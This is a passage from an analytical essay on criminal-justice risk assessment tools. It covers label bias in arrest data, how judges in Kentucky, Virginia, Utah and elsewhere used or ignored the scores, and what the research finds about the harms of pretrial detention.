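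The project was still collecting examples when the researchers described it, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone resolve a conflict or stay out of prison. Its possible benefits are also much smaller than those of Salib's proposal, because helping practitioners write agendas faster would not get anyone released. But the practitioners decided what the system was for, and prisoners would have no such say over a release algorithm.

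Even these modest uses carry a risk. Some practitioners wanted software to transcribe sessions in which people may admit to serious harm. Unless the law protects those transcripts, a prosecutor could ask for them.

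## Whether arrest records measure crime or policing

Salib's plan to release the lowest-risk prisoners first depends on a ranking that is right about crime, as does a court's decision to jail people with high risk scores. But most tools rank people by their chance of a new arrest, and most crimes never lead to one. Many victims don't call the police, and only 46 percent of the violent offences and 18 percent of the property offences that police recorded in 2017 led to an arrest, according to FBI figures in Mayson's 2019 law review article *Bias In, Bias Out*.

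This problem is called label bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that it occurs when researchers can't observe the outcome they care about and train a tool on an imperfect record of it. A tool trained on arrests predicts arrests, which depend both on what people do and on how closely police watch them. Random gaps in the record would do limited damage, but gaps that follow police patrols are worse because the tool also learns patrol patterns.

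### A calibrated score that is wrong about crime

Suppose a city has two districts, with 1,000 released defendants in each. In both, half of the defendants have a 50 percent chance of committing an offence in the next two years, and half have a 25 percent chance. Police catch 80 percent of the offenders in one district and 40 percent in the other. A tool that learned these patterns from arrest records would give the following scores:

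| | True chance of an offence | Score where police catch 80% | Score where police catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 higher-risk people in each district | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 500 lower-risk people in each district | 25% | 20% | 10% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated to arrest. In both districts, 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent have a new arrest, so an auditor who checked calibration against arrest records would find nothing wrong. But among people with that score, those in the lightly policed district are twice as likely to commit an offence as those in the heavily policed one. A court that jailed everyone with a score above 30 percent would jail 500 people from the heavily policed district and nobody from the other, where 500 people are just as likely to offend.

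Giving a risk assessment tool more data can make it worse at estimating who will commit crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two hypothetical people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on conduct, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, but he is still more likely to be arrested again. A tool that predicts arrests and knows his address will therefore raise his risk score when it should lower it.

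They turn this into a rule. Let Y be offending, Y′ arrest, Z the neighbourhood, and X everything else the tool knows. For models in which the prediction changes in a straight line with Z, designers should leave Z out if

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

The condition is that, among people who are otherwise alike, the neighbourhood is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Designers can work out the association with arrests from their data, but they have to guess the association with crime because nobody observes actual offending. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, they had to simulate later offending, and the case for leaving out the neighbourhood depended on what they assumed about its effect on crime.

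Statisticians have tried to model the hidden offending directly. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) starts from the same example. But statisticians can't tell from arrests alone how large a correction to make. In the two districts, an arrest rate of 20 percent could mean that 25 percent of people offend and police catch most of them, or that 50 percent offend and police catch fewer than half.

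### Drugs and violence

The best evidence that arrests reflect policing comes from drug arrests. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. Mayson reports that the same appears to be true of drug arrests overall. Surveys of drug use are imperfect evidence because they don't measure how often people buy or sell in public. A Seattle study cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues partly avoids this problem by using surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did, because of where the city concentrated its police.

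Violence is different. Researchers who defend arrests for violent crime as a measure point out that police have less discretion over them, and that the racial mix of offenders whom victims describe roughly matches the mix of people arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the measure on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. If police arrested Black offenders more readily, the Black arrest rates should be higher. They were lower for every offence:

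| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where people live. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 percent of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowers the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan.

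Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving assaults and robberies when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The second explanation could reconcile the findings on drugs and violence, because years of street stops and drug arrests could make people reluctant to act as witnesses. The same neighbourhood could then have too many arrests for minor offences and too few for robbery.

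These results count against Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument that arrests for violence also exaggerate the danger from Black defendants. In these states, a tool trained on arrests for robbery or assault might well underestimate that danger. But the results don't show that arrests measure violent crime accurately. The data leave out crimes that victims never reported, some police departments may have sent incomplete records, and most Hispanic people are recorded as white. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the details of each incident, the apparent effect of the offender's race changed in size and even direction from one subset of cases to another. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool could also badly underestimate reoffending by sex offenders of any race.

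The direction of the error therefore depends on what a tool predicts. A "new arrest" in the PSA can be a citation for a trivial offence, which makes it one of the poorer measures of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that many tools still count arrests for any new crime, including drug offences, despite the well-known problems with this measure.

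### Charges that nobody proves

Police also affect what goes into a score. An officer who brings someone to jail chooses the charges to book them on, with almost no oversight. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, give the example of a person caught with one illegal gun but booked for three. Prosecutors can drop inflated charges, but they usually take about 48 hours to decide, and the PSA report is due within 24.

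The PSA's scores for missing court and for a new arrest don't use the current charge, but its violence flag does. San Francisco had also added its own rules. During its trial of the tool in 2016 and 2017, a booking for robbery or certain other offences automatically led to "release not recommended", whatever the scores. If an officer there had booked Sam Doyle for robbery instead of theft, his age and record would not have affected the recommendation.

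Lum and colleagues matched 1,916 of these assessments to court records. For the cases that had ended, they recalculated the recommendation using only the charges that led to a conviction. The original recommendation had been stricter in 27 percent of cases. Serious charges had triggered the automatic rule in 29 percent of cases, but would have triggered it in only 9 percent without the unproven charges.

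Unproven charges triggered the automatic rule more often for Black defendants, but the overall effect was almost the same for them (27.2 percent) as for everyone else (27.5 percent). This is probably because their scores had already put more of them at or near the strictest recommendation, so the extra charge made no difference. A county that made its recommendations more lenient could therefore expose a previously hidden racial gap.

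The 27 percent figure could be too high, because an unproven charge may still be true and some defendants pleaded guilty in another case as part of a deal. It could also be too low, because people sometimes plead guilty to inflated charges. The study shows that a tool with a public formula and no interview can still depend on an officer's judgment on the night of the arrest, but it doesn't show how judges responded.

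### Missed hearings and borrowed data

Courts usually know that a defendant missed a hearing but not why, and Gouldin objects that their records lump flight together with forgetfulness. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *It's COMPASlicated* that the resulting errors fall unevenly by race and income, because some people have more trouble with work, transport and scheduling. The usual yes-or-no measure also leaves out the hearings a person attended, so someone who came to nine out of ten can look the same as someone who left the state. These faults are probably the easiest to fix, because a clerk could record every hearing and the reason for each absence.

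Bao and colleagues focus mainly on how computer scientists use such records. Researchers who invent a new fairness method often test it on ProPublica's COMPAS data because earlier papers did. But those data follow people for two years, long after many of their cases had closed, so they don't measure the pretrial risk that Broward's judges were meant to consider. The data also list Hispanic as a race. Some researchers who study mislabelled data add artificial errors to the arrest records and treat the original records as correct.

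Researchers can still use a shared dataset to test whether a method has the mathematical properties claimed for it. If a new method halves the gap in false positive rates on the Broward data, the reduction is real, but it concerns predictions of arrest. Bao and colleagues object to presenting such a result as progress towards fairer courts, and they doubt that a good benchmark for criminal justice can exist.

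### When punishment feeds the record

A criminal record also includes earlier judges' decisions, and the PSA adds points for a past sentence to jail or prison. In *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Laufer (2019) asked whether longer sentences lead to more punishment later. He collected records of Philadelphia cases from 2011, reconstructed each person's PSA scores, and compared people with similar scores, records and offences who had received different sentences.

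Among 6,215 people, each extra day in a sentence was associated with 0.129 more days in later sentences, counted up to two years after release, so an extra year would correspond to about 47 more days. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug-dealing offence, each extra day was associated with 0.094 more days.

The comparison can't establish that the longer sentences were the cause. Judges may have given them to people who were already more likely to return, perhaps because of juvenile records that Laufer could not see. The estimates also shrank and became less certain when he followed people for longer. He cites a stronger study from Michigan, which used the random assignment of judges and found that a prison sentence raised the chance of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 percent. He also cites older studies that found little or no effect on crime.

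If officers watch people more closely after a long sentence, they will catch more of them even if their conduct stays the same, and arrest records will overstate the difference in offending. If people lose their jobs because of prison and meet other offenders there, they may commit more crime. A high risk score would then be accurate, but the state would have helped to produce the risk it was measuring.

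Laufer uses a mathematical model called Pólya's urn to show how such effects could build up. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. After one red draw the chance of red is two in three, and after two red draws it is three in four. Two urns that start identical can end up with very different mixtures because of the first few draws. Likewise, if two people behave alike but only one is arrested early on, that person could end up with a much longer record.

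### Mayson's argument

Mayson thinks that biased arrest data are only part of the problem. She argues that all prediction projects past patterns into the future. If an event happened more often to Black people in the past, any competent method will predict it more often for them. A judge relying on intuition does the same, but less precisely, so getting rid of the tools would hide the inequality without removing it.

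Like Green, she separates distorted records, as with marijuana, from real differences in how often groups commit a certain crime. She adds that which group has the higher rate depends on the crime. White men, for instance, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the jobs that make it possible. A tool built to predict that crime would flag very different people, so choosing what to predict is already a political decision.

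Her remedies follow from this distinction. Where arrests are a distorted measure of crime, she thinks officials should stop predicting them, and if there are no fair data on serious crime, they shouldn't predict it or use force based on a prediction. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission came close to this when it concluded that it could not forecast violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Where arrests reflect a real difference in crime, she would keep the prediction but change the response, offering high-risk people help instead of restraint whenever possible. She shares Goel's worry that equalizing a tool's results across races can backfire. In one study she cites, a tool adjusted to flag Black and white juveniles at equal rates missed 98 percent of the Black juveniles who were later arrested for violence. Since most violence is between people of the same race, many of the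 victims would be Black.

Risk assessment tools are trained on incomplete records, so the comparison to a mirror doesn't fit them well. Rambachan and Roth showed that selective detention can reverse a bias in the data, and the arrest rates in Memphis suggest that a tool may understate violence in some Black neighbourhoods.

As a public defender in New Orleans, she found that she could infer little about a Black man from three past arrests, because police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, but a good deal about a white man. Like Hellman, she suggests letting a tool consider race so that it can give such arrests less weight. That should work if the tool predicts serious crime. If it predicts any arrest, it may instead raise a Black man's score, because police are likely to arrest him again for something trivial, so officials would first have to change the outcome it predicts.

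### Asking the people whom police watch

In *Discredited Data*, the legal scholar Okidegbe (2022) argues that pretrial tools go wrong partly because designers build them entirely from what she calls carceral knowledge sources, meaning police, pretrial agencies and courts. She wants designers to draw on the communities those institutions affect most, whose knowledge designers have usually dismissed. According to Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023), engineers might consult judges about what a tool should do but are much less likely to ask people in prison.

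Saifee's *Aggregation at the Bottom* describes a Chicago trial that recruited more than 2,400 men at high risk of gun violence and randomly offered some of them jobs and therapy. An algorithm using police data had picked some of the men, and local outreach workers had picked others. Among the men the outreach workers had picked, the offer reduced arrests for shootings and homicides by 79 percent over 20 months, and the number of men who were victims of such crimes by 43 percent. The effects differed by how the men had been chosen, which suggests that the workers knew something that wasn't in the police data.

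The outreach workers may have been identifying who was ready to accept help rather than who was most dangerous. They were also nominating people for a job, whereas neighbours might say far less, or settle old scores, if their information could put someone in jail. Okidegbe's proposal therefore looks more promising for deciding what a tool should measure, and whom to help, than for supplying facts about individual defendants.

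### If the records were perfect

Better measures would answer a good part of the critique. A tool could predict only serious offences, leaving out drug possession and minor citations. Researchers could check it against confidential surveys of self-reported offending, which Bao and colleagues say improve the measurement of violence. They could also publish how the results would change under different assumptions about unrecorded crime. These steps would show whether a claim of fairness depends on a favorable assumption, though they would not reveal the true crime rates.

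Movva objects that researchers read arrest data as fixed traits of individuals, when the data describe how police deal with different groups. That objection would be much weaker if the records were complete. Mayson's point about real differences would still hold, and so would Barabas's point about how data make confinement seem natural, because a true account of what people did can't show that jail is the right response.

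Suppose the city with two districts obtained a perfect record of every offence and retrained its tool. The higher-risk people in both districts would score 50 percent and the lower-risk people 25 percent, so where someone lived would no longer affect their score. If the court kept its cutoff at 30 percent, it would jail 1,000 people instead of 500. Half of those 1,000 would have committed no offence if released.

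## Whether the tools have reduced jailing in practice

The court in that example jails everyone above its cutoff and releases everyone else. Real judges see a score and then decide for themselves, so even an accurate and fair tool may change very little. Researchers have studied what judges in several states did after receiving scores or recommendations, and the results fall far short of the 41.9 percent cut in jailing projected in the New York simulation.

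### Kentucky

In 2011, after its jail and prison populations had grown for a decade, Kentucky passed a law to reduce them. Pretrial officers had scored defendants' risk for years, but judges didn't have to consider the scores. The new law required judges to consider them and to release everyone rated low or moderate risk without money bail, unless the judge had a reason not to.

In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance with the law would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. Some judges released more than 70 percent of these defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37 percent without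 money bail.

Kentucky judges could depart from the recommendation with very little effort. They usually set bail over the phone, after a pretrial officer has told them the risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes how a judge could satisfy the law by saying a few words such as "flight risk".

The law had a larger effect on who had to pay bail than on who was released. In the months after it took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). Many of them would probably have paid and gone home under the old rules, which would explain why the release rate rose so much less. They kept their money, which matters to a poor family, but the law did little to reduce jailing. By early 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that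 "judges were going back to their prior ways."

### Recommendations as political cover

Most studies can't separate the effect of a risk score from that of a recommendation because courts introduce both at once. Kentucky's law made it possible to separate them. The scoring method stayed the same from March 2011 until mid-2013, and most judges seem to have been hearing the risk levels before June 2011, when low and moderate scores, but not high ones, began to come with a recommendation.

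Albright used about 131,000 bail decisions to compare low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the change. Judges had been releasing 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. For people just under the line between moderate and high risk, the estimated effect was 7.6 points, or 6.2 after adjusting for judges who had probably not consulted the risk levels before the law.

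If judges already knew the risk, why did a recommendation change their decisions? Albright's explanation is blame. In a simple model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct) × blame for releasing > P(cannot pay) × cost of jailing

Suppose Sam Doyle has a 20 percent chance of missing court or being arrested again, and the judge would take 10 units of blame if either happened. There is a 50 percent chance that Doyle can't pay bail, and jailing him would put a burden of 3 units on the judge. The expected blame from releasing him is 2 units and the expected burden from setting bail is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature recommends release and thereby takes half the blame, the judge's expected blame falls to 1 and Doyle goes home, even though his risk hasn't changed.

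Albright's data fit this account but can't show what judges were thinking. The same mechanism could work against defendants, since a judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes on extra blame. Albright mentions the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed six people. Part of the complaint was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

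Where to draw the line is therefore a political choice with large consequences. Kentucky's scale ran from 0 to 24 points, and the tool recommended release for scores up to 13, which covered 90 percent of cases. To match what judges were already doing, it would have recommended release only for scores below 4. With the same scores, a line at 2 would have encouraged judges to set money bail more often than before.

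The recommendation also created a racial gap in who avoided money bail. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid it. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Their response was about 4 points smaller for each 10-point increase in that share. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer less political cover in racially mixed counties, although other differences between the judges could also explain the pattern.

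Both groups gained, so the reform helped Black defendants even as it widened a disparity. An audit of the scores would have missed the gap because it appeared among people with the same scores and recommendations.

### Virginia

Virginia introduced its tool at sentencing. After the state lengthened sentences for violent crime and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their terms, legislators worried about overcrowding. They asked the sentencing commission to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter stay in jail. The tool went statewide in 2002. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

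The share of these people whom judges diverted to a lighter punishment went from 34 to 33 percent, and the share who went to jail or prison went from 81 to 82 percent. Judges again differed widely. The strictest diverted about 20 percent of the people whom the tool classed as low risk, and the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* likewise found that Virginia judges used the scores very unevenly and disagreed about whether to use them in sentencing at all.

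Judges did respond to the tool, though these averages hide it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for diversion. These people are nearly identical in risk, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come mainly from the tool's recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

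Judges had therefore punished people with low scores less and people with high scores more, and the total amount of punishment stayed the same. Some people served longer sentences because of a tool that the legislature had adopted to relieve overcrowding. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this shift reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason for the disappointing result is that judges and the tool treated youth in opposite ways. Young people reoffend more, so age counts heavily in almost every risk score. Judges have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame, and in Virginia they often spared those with high scores. Even so, adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation,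 the relative increase would have been 15 percentage points, and young defendants' sentences would have grown by 53 percent relative to older defendants'. The largest change would have been for people under 23, such as Doyle.

This supports the objection that the New York simulation may have counted deliberate leniency as a mistake, and so overestimated how much an algorithm could improve on judges.

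Virginia also introduced a separate tool for sex offenders. Legislators had meant the other tool, which had no overall effect, to reduce punishment, but they meant this one to increase it. It could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence for people with high scores. Judges did give longer sentences to people just above its cutoff, but sentences for sex offences fell overall, apparently because of the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political attack. This explanation is tentative because the number of cases was fairly small, but it matches Albright's account of Kentucky.

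Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that risk assessment in Virginia produced no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. Their simulations indicate that strict adherence to the tool would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that strict adherence would also have slightly increased reoffending.

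### New Jersey

Supporters of the tools can point to New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included the PSA and nearly ended cash bail. Statewide totals can't show how much each change contributed, because every county made both changes.

Kentucky offers a rough comparison with New Jersey. It told judges to release people on the basis of a score but let them keep setting money bail, and the release rate briefly rose by 4 percentage points. New Jersey's restriction on cash bail therefore probably caused much of its reduction in jailing.

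The states also choose their judges differently, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) point out. New Jersey's governor appoints judges, and both governors of the period supported the reform. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them. A crime by a released defendant attracts far more attention than a needless detention, so a judge facing an election has a motive to override a recommendation of release.

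### Two randomised trials

A trial can isolate the tool's effect by giving judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others. The first such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered 1,891 cases. When the judge had the PSA, the decisions matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judge's error rates for reoffending were about the same with or without the PSA, for both men and women and across racial groups.

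The result rules out a very large effect but not a small one. With rates near 30 percent, chance alone could easily produce a 4-point gap between the two halves of a trial this size, so a change as large as Kentucky's brief gain could have gone unnoticed.

Another difficulty is that only one judge took part. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, explain that the judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. People like to decide similar cases the same way. A judge who gets a score only half the time might ignore it, or learn from it and apply the lesson to the other half. Either response would make the two halves look alike and hide an effect that the tool might have if the judge saw the score in every case.

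Raji and Liu model other ways a judge's use of scores could change during an experiment. The judge might stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, or lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. These are good reasons for caution about the Dane County results. But in Kentucky and Virginia, judges had the tool in all eligible cases and its influence faded, which weakens the suggestion that full adoption would produce a much larger effect.

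The Utah trial is larger and less discouraging. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 people arrested in four counties. The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge would see each person's PSA. Utah judges work alone when they make the first bail decision, using a file on a screen. They see the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they choose to look up, and, in half the trial's cases, the PSA with its recommendation. There is no hearing, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer gets to speak.

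The table follows from the trial's counts and percentages. "Release" here means that the judge didn't require cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommendation was release | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release | 18% | 24% |
| Judge chose release when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Judge chose release when the PSA did not recommend it | 15% | 16% |
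| New arrest within two years | 16% | 17% |

The increase in the judges' release decisions, from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, is probably real, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points in a trial of this size. Nearly all of the increase came from cases where the PSA recommended release. The difference in new arrests is small enough to be due to chance.

Even so, judges who saw a recommendation of release rejected it 72 percent of the time. The figures don't show that anyone spent fewer days in jail, because some people would have paid the bail and others stayed locked up because of another case or an immigration hold. The trial left out people whose out-of-state records Utah's software couldn't read.

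In Utah, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 48 percent of cases when they saw it and about 42 percent when they didn't, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. An agreement rate like Dane County's 70 percent therefore doesn't measure how much the PSA changed judges' decisions.

The two trials' results may differ partly because the PSA's recommendations were more lenient than judges' existing decisions in Utah and stricter in Dane County. In Utah, the PSA recommended release more than three times as often as judges chose it without the tool. In Dane County, according to an analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the PSA on its own would have been needlessly strict more often than the judge was. A judge there who deferred to the tool might well have set cash bail for more people. A county that wants to jail fewer people should therefore compare the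 recommendations with its judges' current decisions before adopting a tool.

### Why judges follow some scores and not others

The judges Esthappan interviewed said they used the scores selectively. In routine cases with minor charges, a score helped them get through a short hearing, even if they doubted the tool. In cases of sexual violence or violence against a partner, they tended to trust their own judgment. They could also use a score to support a decision they already favoured, or to deflect some of the blame if the decision turned out badly.

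People don't always describe their own decisions accurately, but these accounts help explain the numbers. A judge who accepts the scores in easy cases and sets them aside in hard ones will agree with the tool fairly often and rarely change a decision because of it. The interviews also support Albright's idea that judges value a recommendation partly for the protection it gives them.

Judges' overrides of the scores would matter less if judges were usually right to make them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial tool. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 70 miss court or are arrested again. The comparison is whether that number would have been higher or lower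 if the court had instead released the 70 defendants with the lowest scores. As in the New York studies, the researchers used more lenient judges' cases to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

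The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, so they must have been using useful information it lacked. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They ordered treatment or counselling more often, and in a survey they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges put too much weight on things like an out-of-state address, and became harsher after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people, too few to support firm conclusions about what makes a good judge.

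Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for defendants of different ages and races and got similar results, so mercy towards the young doesn't seem to explain the bad overrides in this city, though it partly did in Virginia. Judges also have less room for mercy in bail decisions, because the law requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

This is strong evidence that most judges should override less often. But the comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it concerns only who goes to jail. A city that banned overrides and kept release rates the same would have fewer missed hearings and new arrests, but just as many people in jail.

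Scores can also change how judges think about other facts. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The cases differed only in whether the defendant was poor or relatively affluent and whether risk assessment information was included. The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one.

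The researchers' explanation is that a judge thinking about blame may go easier on a poor defendant who has had a hard life, while a judge thinking about risk may see the same hardship as a reason to expect more crime. A score draws the judge's attention to risk. If that is right, leaving income out of a tool's inputs, as the PSA does, wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge can still see that a defendant is poor. However, the judges were reading a written case, and nobody went to prison because of their answers.

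### What small effects mean for each side

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The most favourable evidence they cite is a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found a combined odds ratio for incarceration of 0.63. In a court that had been jailing 40 percent of defendants, that would mean a fall to about 30 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers who pooled them rated the evidence as weak. A county that adopts a tool has often decided to jail fewer people and may be changing other rules at the same time, as New Jersey did, so a simple before-and-after comparison can easily attribute the effects of the whole reform to the tool.

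Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare research on the tools to the stages of drug testing. Checking a tool's accuracy is like an early safety trial, and measuring what happens when judges use it is like the large final trial a drug must pass before doctors can prescribe it. But courts across much of the country were already using the tools when the first randomised trial reported its results.

The record is a serious problem for supporters, whose case for the tools rests mainly on how much better decisions could be. An algorithm may choose better than judges, as the New York simulation and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest, but a county doesn't benefit from a better ranking if its judges set aside most of the recommendations. The best results so far are the increase in release without cash bail in Utah and the larger but temporary one in Kentucky. Both came from recommendations far more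 lenient than the judges' usual practice, which suggests that the gain came more from a policy of releasing more people than from better prediction. A legislature could adopt such a policy without a score, by recommending release for everyone facing certain charges.

The same findings count against the claim that the tools drive incarceration. Jailing didn't rise noticeably when Virginia adopted the tool, and Utah's judges required cash bail less often when they saw the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges defer to the scores too readily. American jails and prisons were full long before most courts had these tools, and judges who never see a score can be very strict.

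The tools can have large effects on individuals even when the average effect is small. In Virginia, a point or two on the score could decide whether someone went to prison, and people with high scores served more time than they would have without the tool. Young defendants did worse relative to older ones. In the courts that relied on the scores most, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white. Critics are right that a score can help send a particular person to prison, even though the tools haven't led to much more imprisonment overall.

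The trials also can't test the broader critique. Each one compares judges who see a score with judges who don't, and both groups can jail people who haven't been convicted, so the results can't show whether judges should have that power.

### A score that nobody can overrule

All these effects are small largely because judges were free to disagree with the tool. Louisiana's parole board lost that freedom in 2024, when a low TIGER rating became a condition of getting a hearing.

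The cancelled hearings that ProPublica and Verite News counted are direct evidence of what the rule did, though the board might have denied some of those prisoners parole anyway. Nobody has yet determined how much of the later fall in parole releases was due to the score and how much to the state's other changes.

In Louisiana, a low rating gets a prisoner only a hearing, where a single board member's vote can still keep him in prison. A prisoner with a moderate rating gets no hearing, and the board cannot set aside a score that keeps someone in prison, whatever the evidence. By contrast, a judge in Kentucky could set aside a recommendation of release by saying two words over the phone.

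## How much harm detention does and what risk could justify it

An official who detains someone because of a risk, with or without a risk score, has decided that avoiding the risk justifies the time that person spends locked up. Accuracy and fairness metrics don't measure the harm of detention, and even Salib's bias-impact measures how many people suffer it but not how badly. Economists have measured part of this harm for people awaiting trial.

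### Comparing strict and lenient judges

People jailed before trial tend to do worse than people who are released. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) describes a review that pooled 143 results from 57 American studies and found that detention was associated with harsher outcomes on every measure except whether prosecutors reduced the charges. But judges tend to jail people who already look guiltier or riskier, so a simple comparison can't show that detention caused the difference.

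In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) addressed this problem using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, with records on more than 420,000 defendants. Suppose a strict judge jails 500 of 1,000 defendants and a lenient judge jails 400 of a similar 1,000. If courts later convict 514 defendants in the first group and 500 in the second, the 100 extra detentions must account for the 14 extra convictions. Detention would then raise the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, the effect the study found.

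The table shows its main results. The first column of figures is calculated from the percentage changes that Dobbie and colleagues report. "Release" means release after the first bail hearing. Some people detained at that point got out later.

| | Average for detained defendants | Effect of release, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Found guilty | 58% | −14.0 |
| Pleaded guilty | 44% | −10.8 |
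| Missed court | 12% | +15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ended | 16% | +18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ended | 34% | −12.1 |
| Formal job three to four years later | 38% | +9.4 |

Most of detention's effect on convictions comes from guilty pleas. If Sam Doyle is in jail and the prosecutor offers him a sentence equal to the time he has already served, he can go home the same day by pleading guilty, even if the evidence against him is weak. If he is at home, he can wait to see whether the case fails.

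Other studies that use the assignment of judges find this effect in the same direction but differ on its size. Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, found that detention in Philadelphia raised the chance of conviction by 13 percent, through guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have won their cases or seen the charges dropped. Koppel, Bergin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*, put the increase in New York City at 24 percentage points. The estimates should vary somewhat, because each study measures the effect on defendants about whom local judges disagree, and those defendants differ from city to city.

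The method rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a bail judge affects the later case only by jailing or releasing the defendant. This is plausible in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, where different judges handle trials and sentencing, although a family that spends its savings on bail may have less left for a lawyer. The second is that a stricter judge would jail everyone a more lenient judge would, plus some others. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* found that real judges are less consistent than this, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

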